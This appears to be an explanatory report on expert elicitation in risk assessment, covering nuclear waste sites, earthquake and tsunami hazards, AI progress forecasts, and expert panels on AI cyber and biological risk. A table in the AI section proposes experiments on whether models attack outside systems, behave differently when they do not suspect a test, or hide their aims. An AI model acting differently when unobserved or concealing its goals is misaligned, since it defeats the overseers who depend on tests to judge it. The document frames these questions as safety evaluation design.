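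Analysts first list everything that might disturb the site, such as climate change, a volcano or drilling. They may drop any event with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years, and any that would barely change the release of radioactive material. They combine the remaining events into scenarios and run each scenario through a chain of computer models. One model might calculate how much water reaches the waste, the next how much radioactive material dissolves in the water, and a third how far the water carries that material. Many inputs are probability distributions, so the computer draws one value from each, runs the whole chain, and repeats this with new draws.

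The result is a curve that gives the probability of exceeding each size of release. A 1985 standard from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires the chance of exceeding a set limit to be less than 1 in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times that limit to be less than 1 in 1,000. If a hypothetical repository leaked nothing when left alone, but a single borehole through the waste would release twice the limit, the repository could pass only if the chance of such a borehole were below 1 in 10.

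### Four teams and the next 10,000 years

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is a repository for waste from the American nuclear weapons programme, in a bed of salt 655 metres below the New Mexico desert. In early calculations, no radioactive material escaped for 50,000 years if nobody disturbed the site. The main danger was that people who had forgotten about the waste would drill into it while looking for oil, gas or water.

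No experiment can show what people will do thousands of years from now, so Sandia National Laboratories asked 16 experts in fields such as physics, law, sociology and futures research. An outside committee chose them from nominations by professional societies, government agencies and public interest groups. The experts formed four teams of four, named after where their members lived. They visited the site, received training in probability, and each spent about two weeks on the problem over the next two months. At a second meeting, elicitation specialists drew out their probabilities.

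Each team broke the problem down in its own way. The second Washington team, for example, began with the price of resources. For the first 200 years after closure, it gave a 0.7 probability that prices would more than double. It thought companies would drill for gas in the area with a probability of 0.4 if prices rose that much and 0.2 if they did not, which gives

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.34

Companies could drill above the waste only if the government had lost effective control of the site, which the team gave a probability of 0.2. The probability of drilling was therefore 0.34 × 0.2 = 0.068. If companies did drill, the team expected an average of two wells per square mile, so the overall expected number was 0.14 per square mile. The team made a similar estimate for years 200 to 500 and assumed that the resources would be gone after that.

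The published summary gives this team's total as 0.93 boreholes per square mile, which does not follow from these figures. The analyst would get 0.93 only by multiplying by 0.8, the chance that the government keeps control, instead of 0.2, the chance that it loses control. A second error lowers the total. For years 200 to 500 the calculation still uses 0.2, although the team had put the chance of lost control at 0.67 by then. Correcting both errors gives a total of about 0.5. Readers can find such errors because Hora and colleagues printed every step.

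The teams' answers for ordinary drilling differed by a factor of 20:

| Team | Type of intrusion | Chance of at least one in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Drilling for oil and gas | 3.7% |
| Southwest | Drilling and excavation | 6.9% |
| Washington A | Exploring for and extracting resources | 20.2% |
| Washington B | Drilling for oil and gas | 1.0% |

Hora and colleagues did not combine these figures, because the teams had defined the types of intrusion differently. An even wider disagreement arose within the Boston team over how often people would drill wells at the site to dispose of waste fluids. The organisers had not finished this question at the meeting, so they sent it to the team by letter. Three members replied, without giving reasons, and their answers implied chances of intrusion of 1, 29 and 82 per cent. Hora and colleagues had less confidence in these answers than in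 the team's others.

### From futures to a drilling rate

Another panel considered how to mark the site. According to *A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments*, the analysts combined judgements about future societies with the probabilities that markers would survive and would deter people, and obtained an intrusion rate that changed over time. In its simplest form, such a rate is

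λ(t) = d(t) × [1 − s(t) w(t)]

where d is the rate at which people would drill without markers, s is the chance that the markers still stand at time t, and w is the share of drilling that standing markers prevent. If s is 0.8 and w is 0.7, the markers cut the rate by 56 per cent. Two of the four teams suggested considering no markers at all, because a monument might attract the curious. In that case w would be negative and the markers would raise the rate.

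EPA guidance already gave a range for this rate, from 3 to 30 boreholes per square kilometre in 10,000 years. The Boston team's 0.86 per square mile is only 0.33 per square kilometre. For waste covering a tenth of a square kilometre, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − exp(−0.1 × rate), which is 3 per cent at the Boston rate, 26 per cent at the bottom of the EPA's range and 95 per cent at the top. The hypothetical repository, which needs a chance below 10 per cent, would pass at the Boston rate but fail at either end of the EPA's range.

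The EPA's 1996 rule for WIPP requires the DOE to take the drilling rate from the previous 100 years of drilling in the surrounding Delaware Basin. This rate is not necessarily more accurate than an expert estimate, since the next 10,000 years may look nothing like the past century. But anyone can check it, and the DOE cannot lower it by choosing optimistic experts. Under the 1985 standard, analysts also had to ignore intrusions more severe than drilling, which excluded much of what the teams had imagined, such as a later society reopening the site to store more waste. Hora and colleagues thought such qualitative findings were perhaps the panel's most valuable contribution.

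### A rule against needless judgement

The 1996 rule allows an applicant to use expert judgement as long as it does not replace "information that could reasonably be obtained through data collection or experimentation" (40 CFR 194.26). A panel must normally have at least five experts, and at least two thirds of them must work for neither the DOE nor its contractors. Nobody who will use the results may serve on it. The applicant must publish every expert's opinion, including those it did not use, and let the public present its views to the panel.

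The EPA's *CARD No. 26 Expert Judgment* describes how the agency enforced this section. The DOE's October 1996 application reported no expert elicitations. EPA staff reviewed the inputs to the performance assessment and found 149 that rested on professional judgement and were poorly explained. The agency asked the DOE where the numbers came from and told it to hold a formal elicitation for any that were not based on data. The DOE improved its records, and the EPA then accepted 148 of the 149.

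The remaining input was the size of the waste particles. If a drill enters the repository, escaping gas can carry loose waste up the hole, and the amount depends on how finely the waste has broken up. The EPA concluded that it could not determine the sizes from existing data or by experiment. This is plausible, since nobody has a sample of waste that has decayed in salt for thousands of years.

On 25 April 1997 the EPA ordered the DOE to convene an expert panel. Six experts met from 5 to 9 May, and the DOE published its final report on 3 June. Two of the six were DOE contractors, the most the rule allowed. The panel produced a model that predicts the sizes of waste particles from the processes inside the repository. The DOE used it to estimate how well the waste would resist being scoured away by drilling fluid.

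EPA staff watched the meetings and audited the records. They found no violations, and their only recommendation was to send a postcard to everyone who had commented. The audit covered the selection of experts, their training and the documents, so it does not show that the particle sizes are right. The rule had its main effect earlier, when the EPA asked for the source of every number and learned that 148 of them did not need a panel.

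### Volcanoes near Yucca Mountain

The DOE planned to put the country's spent reactor fuel in a different repository, under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Small volcanoes had erupted in the region, and a dike (a sheet of magma rising through a crack) might one day cut through the waste. *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith and Perman, 1996) describes how a panel of ten experts estimated the chance of this happening. The organisers followed an approach close to SSHAC's, with four workshops, two field trips and a two-day interview with each expert.

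The volcanic record contained only about ten eruptive events in five million years, and experts disagreed about how to count them. The cones in one valley could have come from one event or five, or from seven if some lay hidden underground. Estimates of the age of the youngest volcano ranged from 5,000 to 100,000 years.

The panel's mean estimate was a 1.7 in 100 million chance per year that a dike would cut the repository. Volcanic events occur about once in 500,000 years, so roughly one in 120 would hit the repository. Over 10,000 years the chance is about 1 in 5,900, which is 1.7 times the 1 in 10,000 threshold for dropping an event from a performance assessment. A modestly lower mean could have removed volcanoes from the analysis.

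### Nevada's objections

The state of Nevada opposed the repository. In January 1996, while the panel was finishing its work, Steve Frishman of the state's Nuclear Waste Projects Office criticised the method before the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, an independent federal body (transcript of the *Winter Board Meeting*, 1996). He said that site studies should describe a "state of nature", whereas expert judgement can only describe a "state of knowledge". With better data, the DOE might not have needed a panel on volcanoes.

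Frishman suspected that the DOE turned to experts because they were cheaper and quicker than measurements. An earlier DOE exercise had concluded that one rock layer was such a good barrier that it needed no further study. The DOE had also left volcanoes and earthquakes off its list of the main issues for isolating the waste before the volcanic panel had reported. Frishman also doubted that the organisers had chosen a panel with a wide enough range of views and, like Zanetti and colleagues, objected to averaging the experts' answers into results that none of them would give.

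Kevin Coppersmith, who led the study, told the same meeting that scientists use judgement on every complex problem, usually without writing it down. A panel makes that judgement explicit. More than 30 other scientists, including some from the University of Nevada, had presented data or led field trips.

The NRC, which would have to license the repository, shared some of the state's concerns. Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996), in *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation*, recall that NRC staff had criticised the DOE in 1989 for relying too heavily on expert judgement in place of data. This guidance, also known as NUREG-1563, lists four situations that may justify a formal elicitation:

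- Data are not reasonably obtainable, or an analysis is not practical.
- Uncertainties are large and matter to whether the repository complies.
- More than one conceptual model fits the data.
- Someone has to judge whether a deliberately pessimistic calculation is pessimistic enough.

Kotra and colleagues' examples of data that are not reasonably obtainable include results from tests that would damage the site's ability to hold waste, observations of processes too slow or too large to observe, and prohibitively expensive measurements. The DOE may consider cost and schedule when deciding what is practical. This loophole worried Frishman, because a project short of money can always describe a measurement as impractical. As a safeguard, under the guidance the applicant should re-examine and update the elicitation if new data appear that could change the experts' minds.

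### Drilling for the answer

Data from an aeromagnetic survey, which measures small variations in the magnetic field from the air, appeared in 1999 and showed about 20 anomalies that could be buried volcanoes. Smith, Keenan and colleagues (2003), in *Buried Volcanic Centers Near Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, judged that 19 of them most probably were. The 1996 panel had allowed for only a few buried volcanoes.

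The number of buried volcanoes mattered less than their location and age. If every known anomaly had been a volcano, the mean hazard would have risen by about 40 per cent, which is small compared with the panel's uncertainty. But according to Perry, Cogbill and colleagues in *Updating an Expert Elicitation in the Light of New Data*, young volcanoes buried east of the mountain could have raised the hazard tenfold, because the repository would then lie between two volcanic areas instead of at the edge of one.

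In 2004 the DOE convened a new panel and paid for a more detailed helicopter survey, which found 33 anomalies. The geologists chose ten for drilling, prioritizing those that could change the hazard most. While the drilling was under way, Perry and colleagues predicted that the rock to the east would be basalt from the Miocene, which ended about five million years ago, and so too old to affect the hazard much.

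They were right. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation of the probability* (2008) reports that most of the buried basalt was Miocene. The youngest buried group was about 3.9 million years old and lay 20 to 25 kilometres south of the mountain. Volcanoes younger than the Miocene had formed only to the mountain's south and west.

Even so, the new panel's distribution was wider than the old panel's. Its 5th percentile was about 6 in 10 billion a year and its 95th was 1 in 10 million. The mean was slightly higher than in 1996 and the median slightly lower. The drilling had eliminated the most alarming possibility, but the experts had also considered more kinds of model. In *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, one expert explains that the drilling increased confidence about the ages and positions of past eruptions. It also helped to show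 that a single eruptive event could spread its cones over more than 28 kilometres, so the expert added such events to the model for the next million years.

Frishman was right that better data were obtainable. The government collected them after the first panel had reported, though a strict reading of a rule like the EPA's would have required it to survey first. The new data changed the panel's estimate little. The panel's method had also helped geologists work out which anomalies to drill, which would have been harder without a model of the hazard. By then scientists outside the panel had reached similar figures. The Las Vegas Sun's *Panel reiterates chances slim of volcano affecting Yucca* (2005) quotes the geophysicist William Hinze, an adviser to the NRC, as saying that most scientifically acceptable estimates fell between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million a year.

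### Which AI questions need a panel

If a regulator applied 40 CFR 194.26 to AI, a developer could not ask experts how a system would behave in some untested condition until it had explained why it could not create that condition. Many conditions are untested only because nobody has run the test:

| Question | Possible experiment | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a model attack outside systems when its usual safeguards are on? | Repeat the exercise with the safeguards on | Run it |
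| Does a model that passes standard tests misbehave when it has to format its answers as code? | Change the format | Run it |
| Does good behaviour last through months of unsupervised work? | Let copies work for months in a sealed replica of an office | Run it, unless the decision cannot wait |
| Does the model behave as well when it does not suspect a test? | Disguise some tests as ordinary work | Run it, then ask a panel about the remaining doubt |
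| Would the model misuse control of a real power grid? | Only a simulation, because the real test risks the harm | Ask a panel |
| How will a model behave that nobody has trained yet? | None | Ask a panel |

The second question can be answered only because Dubiński and colleagues changed the format and found the misbehaviour. Before that, an expert could only have guessed. An experiment with the power grid resembles the NRC's example of a test that would damage the site, because it could cause the harm the developer wants to rule out.

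Before running anything, a developer could search for existing results. WIPP's ratio of 148 to 1 may not apply to AI, but AI companies run far more tests than they publish, so a number that looks like a guess to an outsider may be based on a measurement.

The answer to the third question depends on what "reasonably" means. The EPA accepts lack of time as a reason to use expert judgement, and the NRC lets the applicant consider its schedule. A nuclear repository takes decades to plan, so there can be time for a two-year drilling programme. An AI developer sets its own release date, and could make almost any long test unreasonable by choosing an early date. The rule would do little to constrain developers unless someone else decided how long was too long, as the EPA did at WIPP.

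AI developers with time for only a few experiments can use the geologists' method of choosing where to drill. In the earlier tree of rival theories about AI training, that method favors disguised tests, because ordinary tests barely changed the estimated risk. Under the EPA's rule, the developer would have to try disguised tests before asking a panel how likely the system is to be hiding its aims. The panel would then only have to judge how a system that passed those tests would act in situations that no tester can imitate.

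## How elicited estimates have compared with later evidence

Researchers can sometimes check a panel's predictions against later evidence. Such evidence now exists for earthquake maps, a study of shaking at Yucca Mountain, a tsunami study of the Fukushima coast and many AI forecasts. How conclusive it can be depends mostly on how often the predicted event happens.

### One site, one record

Suppose a study estimates that shaking at a site exceeds 0.3 *g* once in 10,000 years, but the true rate could be once in 1,000. Instruments there have a 99.5 per cent chance of recording no such shaking in 50 years if the study is right and a 95 per cent chance if the higher rate is right, so an empty record is likely either way. If the shaking does occur, it favours the higher rate by about ten to one. Someone who was 95 per cent sure of the study before the shaking should still think it more likely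 right than wrong. By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 years without such shaking to show that the rate is no higher than once in 10,000.

Geology can provide records of that length. If a boulder has balanced on a ledge for T years, and shaking strong enough to topple it occurs λ times a year on average, the chance that it is still standing is exp(−λT). Suppose the invented site with six end branches has a boulder that has stood for 20,000 years and would fall at 0.3 *g*. Under the high ground-motion model, its chance of surviving that long was 14 per cent if the largest magnitude is 6.5 and 2 per cent if it is 7.0. Applying Bayes' rule cuts the high model's weight from 0.20 to 0.03 and the mean frequency from 32 to 9 exceedances per million years, a much larger change than two centuries of quiet made to the same tree.

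Real boulders are harder to use because geologists have to estimate how long a boulder has stood in its present position and how hard a push would topple it, and an error in either distorts the result. They also see only the boulders that are still balanced. If a hillside once had 50 balanced boulders and one remains, the calculation should include all 50, but the fallen ones look like any other stones.

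### Pooling many sites

Analysts can also pool records from many sites. Mak and Schorlemmer (2016), in *A Comparison between the Forecast by the United States National Seismic Hazard*, did this for the four editions of the US Geological Survey's national hazard maps published between 1996 and 2014. They counted the sites where shaking since 2000 had exceeded the level that a map forecasts once in, say, 400 years. If 150 independent stations each record for ten years, about 3.7 of them should exceed their 400-year level, but only 0.15 should exceed their 10,000-year level. Even this many stations therefore provide little evidence about the shaking that matters for a reactor.

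California had 690 usable stations with nearly 100,000 records. Neighbouring stations feel the same earthquakes, so Mak and Schorlemmer drew 400 random subsets of about 150 stations that were at least 25 kilometres apart. There were almost no suitable instruments east of the Rockies, so they used the public's responses to an online questionnaire about what they felt, converted into accelerations. The two kinds of record gave similar results in California, where both exist.

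Recorded peak acceleration in California agreed well with the hazard maps at every return period from 10 to 400 years. For slower vibrations (one cycle a second), the maps predicted more shaking than occurred, except at the 400-year return period. In the east, the records were compatible with the maps wherever the two could be compared. That is mildly reassuring about expert judgement, because the eastern maps rely on it more heavily than the California maps do.

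Mak and Schorlemmer also calculated the test's power, because agreement means little if the test could not have detected a disagreement. For shaking expected once in 100 years in California, the test had a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting a map that underestimated the rate by a factor of two or more. For shaking expected once in 400 years, the true rate had to be about three times the forecast for the same chance of detection. With 30 years of records instead of 15, a factor of 2.2 would be enough, but the test would probably still miss an error of less than 50 per cent.

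### The charge that nobody has validated the method

In *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017) wrote that objective testing had never validated PSHA, although governments and industry had used it for almost 50 years. They argued that its assumptions conflict with earthquake physics, and noted that the destructive earthquakes in Armenia in 1988 and Japan in 2011 struck regions that hazard maps had rated as relatively low hazard. In their view, no existing method gives reliable estimates, and officials should treat safety levels as political choices and take responsibility for them.

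In 2011, Geller, Seth Stein and Mian Liu called for objective tests of hazard maps. Other seismologists replied that recent earthquakes might have exposed misunderstandings of the method rather than flaws in it. A region correctly rated as low hazard can still have a destructive earthquake. If a map correctly gives each of 200 regions a 1 in 1,000 chance of a destructive earthquake each year, one of them will have such an earthquake every five years on average.

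Mak and Schorlemmer's results also contradict the word "never", at least for return periods of up to 400 years and for whole regions. However, Mulargia and colleagues are right that nobody has validated estimates of once-in-10,000-years shaking at a single plant, and the statistics above suggest that nobody will soon. A regulator who accepts such an estimate relies on the physics and the experts behind it, and it is fair to ask the regulator to acknowledge this.

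### Shaking that rock could not carry

Yucca Mountain had an earthquake study as well as its volcano panel. The engineers wanted estimates of the shaking expected once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years on rock 300 metres down, the depth of the planned tunnels. Six teams of three experts modelled the faults, and seven experts estimated the ground motion. *Probabilistic seismic hazard analyses for ground motions and fault displacement* (Stepp, Wong and colleagues, 2001) describes structured workshops, shared data and open discussion of preliminary interpretations.

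According to *Earthquake Hazards at Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, the ground-motion experts gave estimates and uncertainties for a grid of magnitudes, distances and types of faulting, and analysts fitted formulas to their answers. The formulas worked as intended for shaking expected as rarely as once in 10,000 years. But the repository's performance assessment could exclude only events less likely than 1 in 100 million a year. When analysts extended the hazard curves to that probability, they got accelerations of roughly 10 *g* and ground velocities above 10 metres a second. The highest acceleration recorded in the magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan in 2011 was 2.99 *g*.

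The bell curve for scatter caused most of this, because it has no upper limit. The hypothetical site has a magnitude 6 earthquake every 100 years, with median shaking of 0.10 *g* and a σ of 0.6. Its once-in-10,000-years shaking is 0.40 *g*, which rises to 1.7 *g* at once in 100 million years and 4.5 *g* at once in a trillion years. Data from ordinary earthquakes support the middle of the bell curve, but nobody has data on its far end.

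Rock, however, has a limited strength. A shear wave that moves the ground at speed v puts a stress on the rock of

τ = ρ β v

where ρ is the density of the rock and β the speed of the wave. With typical values of 2,200 kilograms per cubic metre and 1,900 metres a second, ground moving at 10 metres a second implies a stress of 42 megapascals. If the rock breaks at 20, it cannot transmit more than 4.8 metres a second, however large the earthquake. In 2007 the geophysicists Andrews, Hanks and Whitney simulated the worst ruptures they considered physically possible near the mountain. The highest horizontal speed at the repository was 3.6 metres a second, and the study's mean curve went above that at frequencies below one in a million a year.

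A second limit came from the repository rock, a volcanic tuff 12.8 million years old and full of small cavities that very strong shaking would have cracked. Because the cavities are intact, DOE scientists estimated a ground speed that the rock had never experienced. By the rule of three, shaking at that level occurs less than about once in 4.3 million years, with 95% confidence. A hazard curve that put it at once in a million years would have predicted about 13 occurrences. The DOE used limits of this kind to lower the extreme end of the hazard curve. Balanced rocks near the mountain gave similar evidence, but over thousands of years instead of millions.

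A workshop on these extreme motions spent most of its first day on how they arise and why physical limits might matter (USGS 2006). The report says most earth scientists are unfamiliar with even the basics of probabilistic hazard analysis, let alone the subtler problems at very low probabilities. The experts at Yucca Mountain had not been careless, but their answers described typical earthquakes and the scatter around them, and those answers were then used to estimate motions ten thousand times rarer.

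### A tsunami tree for Fukushima

In Japan the error was in the opposite direction. *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan* (Sakai and colleagues, 2006), by engineers from the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) and an affiliate, used a logic tree to analyze the tsunami hazard on the coast at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The engineers sensibly justified the work by noting that a tsunami could still exceed the height a plant was designed to withstand.

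Trees of this type had branches for the zones that produce tsunamis, the size and frequency of the earthquakes, the shape of the faults and the error in the calculated tsunami heights. Annaka, Satake and Sakakiyama explain in *Logic-tree Approach for Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis* that the median heights came from computer simulations, the weights for rival hypotheses from a questionnaire to tsunami and earthquake experts, and the weights for errors in the heights from historical data.

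TEPCO had designed the plant's defences for a 5.7-metre tsunami. After the accident, Reuters reported that the 2006 paper's most pessimistic assumptions gave about a 10 per cent chance in 50 years of a tsunami that could test or overrun those defences, which is equivalent to once in 475 years. Higher waves were less likely on the same curve. According to TEPCO, the largest wave to reach the plant on 11 March 2011 was 14 metres high (Epstein 2011, *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake*). The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) describes the tsunami as being on a scale that occurs once every thousand years.

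The earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 and ruptured an area about 500 by 200 kilometres. Official Japanese assessments had divided the offshore trench into segments and had not allowed for so many of them breaking together. Experts who weighted the branches on a questionnaire could not give credence to a rupture that was not on it. Geologists had found evidence for such a rupture in sand that a tsunami carried far inland near Sendai in the year 869. At a SSHAC workshop, a proponent could have argued for a branch based on that sand, but it is impossible to know whether the evaluators would have given it much weight.

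The tree was also a research exercise that could not feed into safety decisions. Japanese regulators at the time asked companies to design for a chosen worst case and did not require a hazard curve. In 2008 TEPCO separately calculated a possible tsunami height of 15.7 metres from one assumed earthquake, but asked the JSCE for further study before building anything. So a better tree might not have protected the plant.

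### Forecasts of AI progress

Evidence about AI forecasts arrives much faster. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people, some of them specialists in the subjects and others superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known.

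Both specialists and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. On three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the specialists had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. The worst miss was the Olympiad, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent. If the four questions were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of the combined result. But a general speed-up in AI would raise all four results together, so the misses are closer to one large error than four separate ones.

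Forecasters sometimes overestimated technological progress. Direct air capture plants, which remove carbon dioxide from the air, captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million.

In 2025 the institute started a standing panel known as LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 339 experts who give precise forecasts every month. LEAP also surveys superforecasters and members of the public, and several of its forecasts can already be compared with results. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 readers, who mostly expected fast progress, about AI in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores their forecasts.

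| What they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | 14% (LEAP experts, late 2025) | At least 33%, soon after the survey |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
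| Best score on Cybench, a set of hacking contest tasks, end of 2025 | 62% (AI Digest readers) | 82% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, end of 2025 | 88% (AI Digest readers) | 80.9% |

The first row is less dramatic than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert had not expected 33 per cent until the end of 2030, but a reader pointed out in a comment under the post that the set had 15 problems, so the new model had solved five. In the second row, from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a new model came within about 20 minutes of the panel's forecast for the end of the year while the panel was still answering.

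The largest surprises were in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores 18 months of forecasts, including those Benjamin Todd made as a member of the LEAP panel. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI reached 94 per cent in September 2026.

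The same month, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate for when AI would achieve something of this kind was about 2054. LEAP's experts came closer, giving a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. If the chance were the same each year for 15 years, it would be about 6 per cent a year, which implies that the panel considered a solution within about a year unlikely but quite possible.

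Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compare AI's progress with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that they helped write. In February they found that measurable progress had been running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. The AI Digest readers, who also expected fast progress, forecast a FrontierMath score of 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. But they underestimated leading AI companies' annualised revenue, which they expected to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025 and which reached $30.4 billion.

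Whether a forecast comes true can also depend on how the question is worded. In the spring of 2026, the median LEAP expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the American, British or European authorities would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the suspension did not count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models.

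### A biological threshold, reached early

For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The study reports that, in tests, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

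By their own forecasts, these experts should then have raised their estimate fivefold, but a later survey suggests that experts did not. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked a new group of 77 people about a similar risk for 2028, and their median was again 0.3 per cent. The groups and definitions differed, so this is only weak evidence, but it suggests caution about forecasts of how much a risk would rise if a particular event happened.

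The group's main task was to predict the result of a randomised trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks needed to make a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use AI models from the summer of 2025. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of those with only the internet and 27 per cent of those with AI would complete all three tasks. The results were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent, or about five and four people. Four out of 77 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 1 to 13 per cent, so chance does not explain the gap between the AI result and the 27 per cent forecast.

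Forecasters underestimated what AI could do on a written biology test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the lab. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI raised its rating of its models' biological risk from medium to high during 2025, and that AI Digest readers had put the chance of this at 30 per cent. A company's threshold, a benchmark and a trial with beginners each measure something different, so a panel that predicts one of them well may do badly on another.

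### Experts or trained forecasters

Neither specialists nor superforecasters have been clearly more accurate. Across all the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament, the two groups were almost equally accurate, though specialists did better on AI progress. In the novice trial, superforecasters came closest, with estimates of 8 and 16 per cent, and virologists were furthest off, with 30 and 40 per cent. The samples in that trial were small, and the differences were not statistically significant.

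The pattern may have a simpler explanation than skill. When the two groups disagree about AI, the specialists usually expect more progress, according to the institute's reports on LEAP. They therefore look better when AI advances faster than people expected and worse when it advances more slowly. Telling skill from this general leaning would take some questions where progress was faster than expected and some where it was slower, and the AI questions resolved so far have mostly been of one kind.

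In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. People who thought long-term catastrophe likely and people who thought it very unlikely were about equally accurate on the short-term questions, so seed questions about the next few years would not have helped anyone choose between their views.

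### Too narrow, or missing a branch

A panel can miss the truth because its distribution is too narrow around a reasonable set of possibilities, or because the true possibility is not on the tree, an error Marzocchi and Jordan call ontological.

The Fukushima hazard assessment failed mainly because its logic tree had no branch for a magnitude 9 earthquake, and better weights on the existing branches would not have fixed that. The error in the AI forecasts looks more like one of weighting. Most forecasters had included the fast outcome as a possibility, and a quarter of LEAP's superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 per cent on the programming problems by 2030.

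Todd's explanation of the misses shows that a forecaster can know the right possibilities and still give too narrow a range. Early in 2025 it was unclear whether AI would continue on the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or fall back to the older one, and Todd often forecast a point halfway between. If the slow trend led to a score of 20 per cent and the fast one to 50, a forecast of 30 to 40 would be wrong on either trend. A two-branch tree would have included both outcomes.

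Todd also gave too little weight to a further acceleration. A panel that had left it out would have repeated the mistake in the Japanese tree, and its earlier small misses would have given little warning. Making every range very wide would guard against this, but Mak and Schorlemmer warn that anyone can make a model infallible by adding enough epistemic uncertainty, because then no observation can fall outside its range. A forecast that AI will score between 0 and 100 per cent next year is certain to be right but doesn't help anyone decide whether to release a model.

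## Expert panels on AI risk so far

The forecasts of AI progress mostly predicted what AI systems would be able to do and when. A developer deciding whether to release a system also needs to know how much harm it could cause. Since 2025 a few research groups have asked expert panels about this, using the Delphi method or the IDEA protocol. The experts mostly estimated what criminals might do with AI or how badly AI might affect society, and said little about how a particular system would behave.

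### Five hacking puzzles and a criminal gang

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe a pilot study of one step in a cyberattack. In the scenario, a criminal gang uses tailored fake emails to get into a large American company's network, installs malicious software (malware), and then steals data or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the gang would succeed with the malware, given that the emails had worked.

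Professional forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25 per cent without AI. The organisers used Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking contests, to find out how much AI would add. Cybench measures a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The organisers chose five tasks, with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked how likely the gang would be to succeed if that were the hardest task its AI model could solve.

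The organisers invited 20 experts on cybersecurity and AI, and 11 accepted. Two of these could not attend, two left after an hour, and the organisers removed the answers of two more who had misread the question. The panel met online for two hours in two groups and followed the IDEA protocol, with 15 minutes for each task and only five of those for discussion. These are the averages of the answers they gave after the discussion for the first four tasks, calculated from the published individual estimates:

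| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Find a memory flaw in a program | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Get past a filter on a program's input | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Break out of a restricted program through the data it loads | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |

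The last two rows are based on three people in Group A and two in Group B. Murray and colleagues summarise the results as a 30 to 35 per cent chance of success with early-2025 models, and 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

The two groups agreed about the easiest task, but their estimates diverged on harder ones. Group A argued that many gangs have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B replied that contest puzzles are isolated problems, whereas real malware has to deal with many connected ones, and that few people know how to use a model well. In the fourth row, Group A estimates that the model adds 33 percentage points and Group B estimates eight, so the average of 48 per cent represents neither group's view.

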